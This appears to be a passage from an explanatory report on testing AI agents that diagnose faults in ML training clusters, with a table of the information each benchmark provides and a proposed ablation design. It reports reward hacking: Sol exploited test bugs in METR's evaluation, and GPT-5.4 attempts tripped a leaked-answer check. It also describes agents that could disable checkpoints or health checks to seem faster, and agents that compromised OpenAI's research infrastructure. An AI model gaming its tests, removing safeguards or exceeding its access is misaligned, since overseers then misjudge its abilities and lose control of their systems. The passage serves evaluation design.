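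In OpenAI's best-known demonstration, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a single researcher's prompt, according to The Decoder. An OpenAI researcher said this would once have been work for a senior team. But the prompt gave Sol a fair amount of the team's knowledge in writing, including training configurations, the choice of GPUs, the launch scripts and how to check the run. OpenAI redacted part of the prompt before showing it, so outsiders can't see everything Sol was told. To learn what Sol could do without this help, someone would have to repeat the run with those instructions removed.

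Outside measurements are also hard to make. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete on its own, measured by the time a person would need. Sol cheated unusually often, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test. With those attempts discarded, METR estimated 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, but didn't consider this a robust measurement. METR also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying partly on scores supplied by OpenAI.

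Cheating would matter on a cluster, where speed seems like a clear measure of success. An agent could shorten the average training step by turning off checkpoints or health checks, and an engineer would have to notice that the repair had removed a safeguard.

Giving agents live access has other risks. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. A test that gives the agent only saved files doesn't account for such disruption and can't show how useful access to the real cluster would be.

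### What the agents had to work with

The table lists the information available in each test or system. A dash means that the published description doesn't mention it.

| Test or system | Code | Logs and readings | Past faults | Runbooks | Staff messages | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No, saved files only |
| OpenAI's 41 bugs | Yes | Experiment records | – | – | – | – |
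| DistDebug-Bench | Yes | If attached to the report | Sometimes, as links | No | Only the original report | No |
| Microsoft's agents | – | Yes | Yes | A knowledge base of failure types | – | Planned, but used offline |
| Tencent's agents | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Tools for further checks |
| OpenAI's agents at work | Yes | Yes | – | – | From the researcher in charge | Yes, with restrictions |

The most obvious gap in these reports is that none tests whether access to staff messages helps an agent. If a large part of what engineers know passes through conversation, as Collins and Thorne argue, an agent that can read the team's channel might do much better than one with only logs.

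A company could measure the value of each source of information by giving an agent faults that its engineers had already solved, along with everything the engineers had at the time. It would then repeat the test, removing a different source each time. This is better than starting with none and adding them one at a time, because a log may be useless without the code needed to interpret it.

Each source needs its own precautions:

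- For logs and readings, the agent should still get the first description of the symptom, as the engineer on call would.
- A runbook should cover some of the faults and not others. The comparison should include a runbook of the same length about something else, since the skill-file experiments found that extra instructions can do harm.
- Past faults should include only those that the team had solved before the new one began.
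- Staff messages should stop at the moment the agent starts work, because someone will soon post the answer.

When Jiang and colleagues left later code changes in the files, 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4 set off their check for leaked answers. After they removed the changes, 4 attempts did.

Testing whether live access helps an agent requires a different method, because the machines involved in past faults have already been repaired. Engineers would have to stage faults on a spare part of the cluster, as some teams already do to train newcomers. One agent could run new tests on the machines while another received only the readings taken when the fault began.

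The company would also need many faults. With 41 faults, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if removing a source changed the result on at least six, all in the same direction, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Agents give different answers on different attempts, so each agent would have to try every fault several times.

The company could give the same files to an experienced engineer from elsewhere to test whether the agent lacks skill or information. If the outside engineer solves a fault that the agent couldn't, the agent lacks skill. If both fail where the company's own engineers succeeded, the files are probably missing something. The outside engineer and the agent could then ask the company's engineers questions, and the company could write down the answers that helped.
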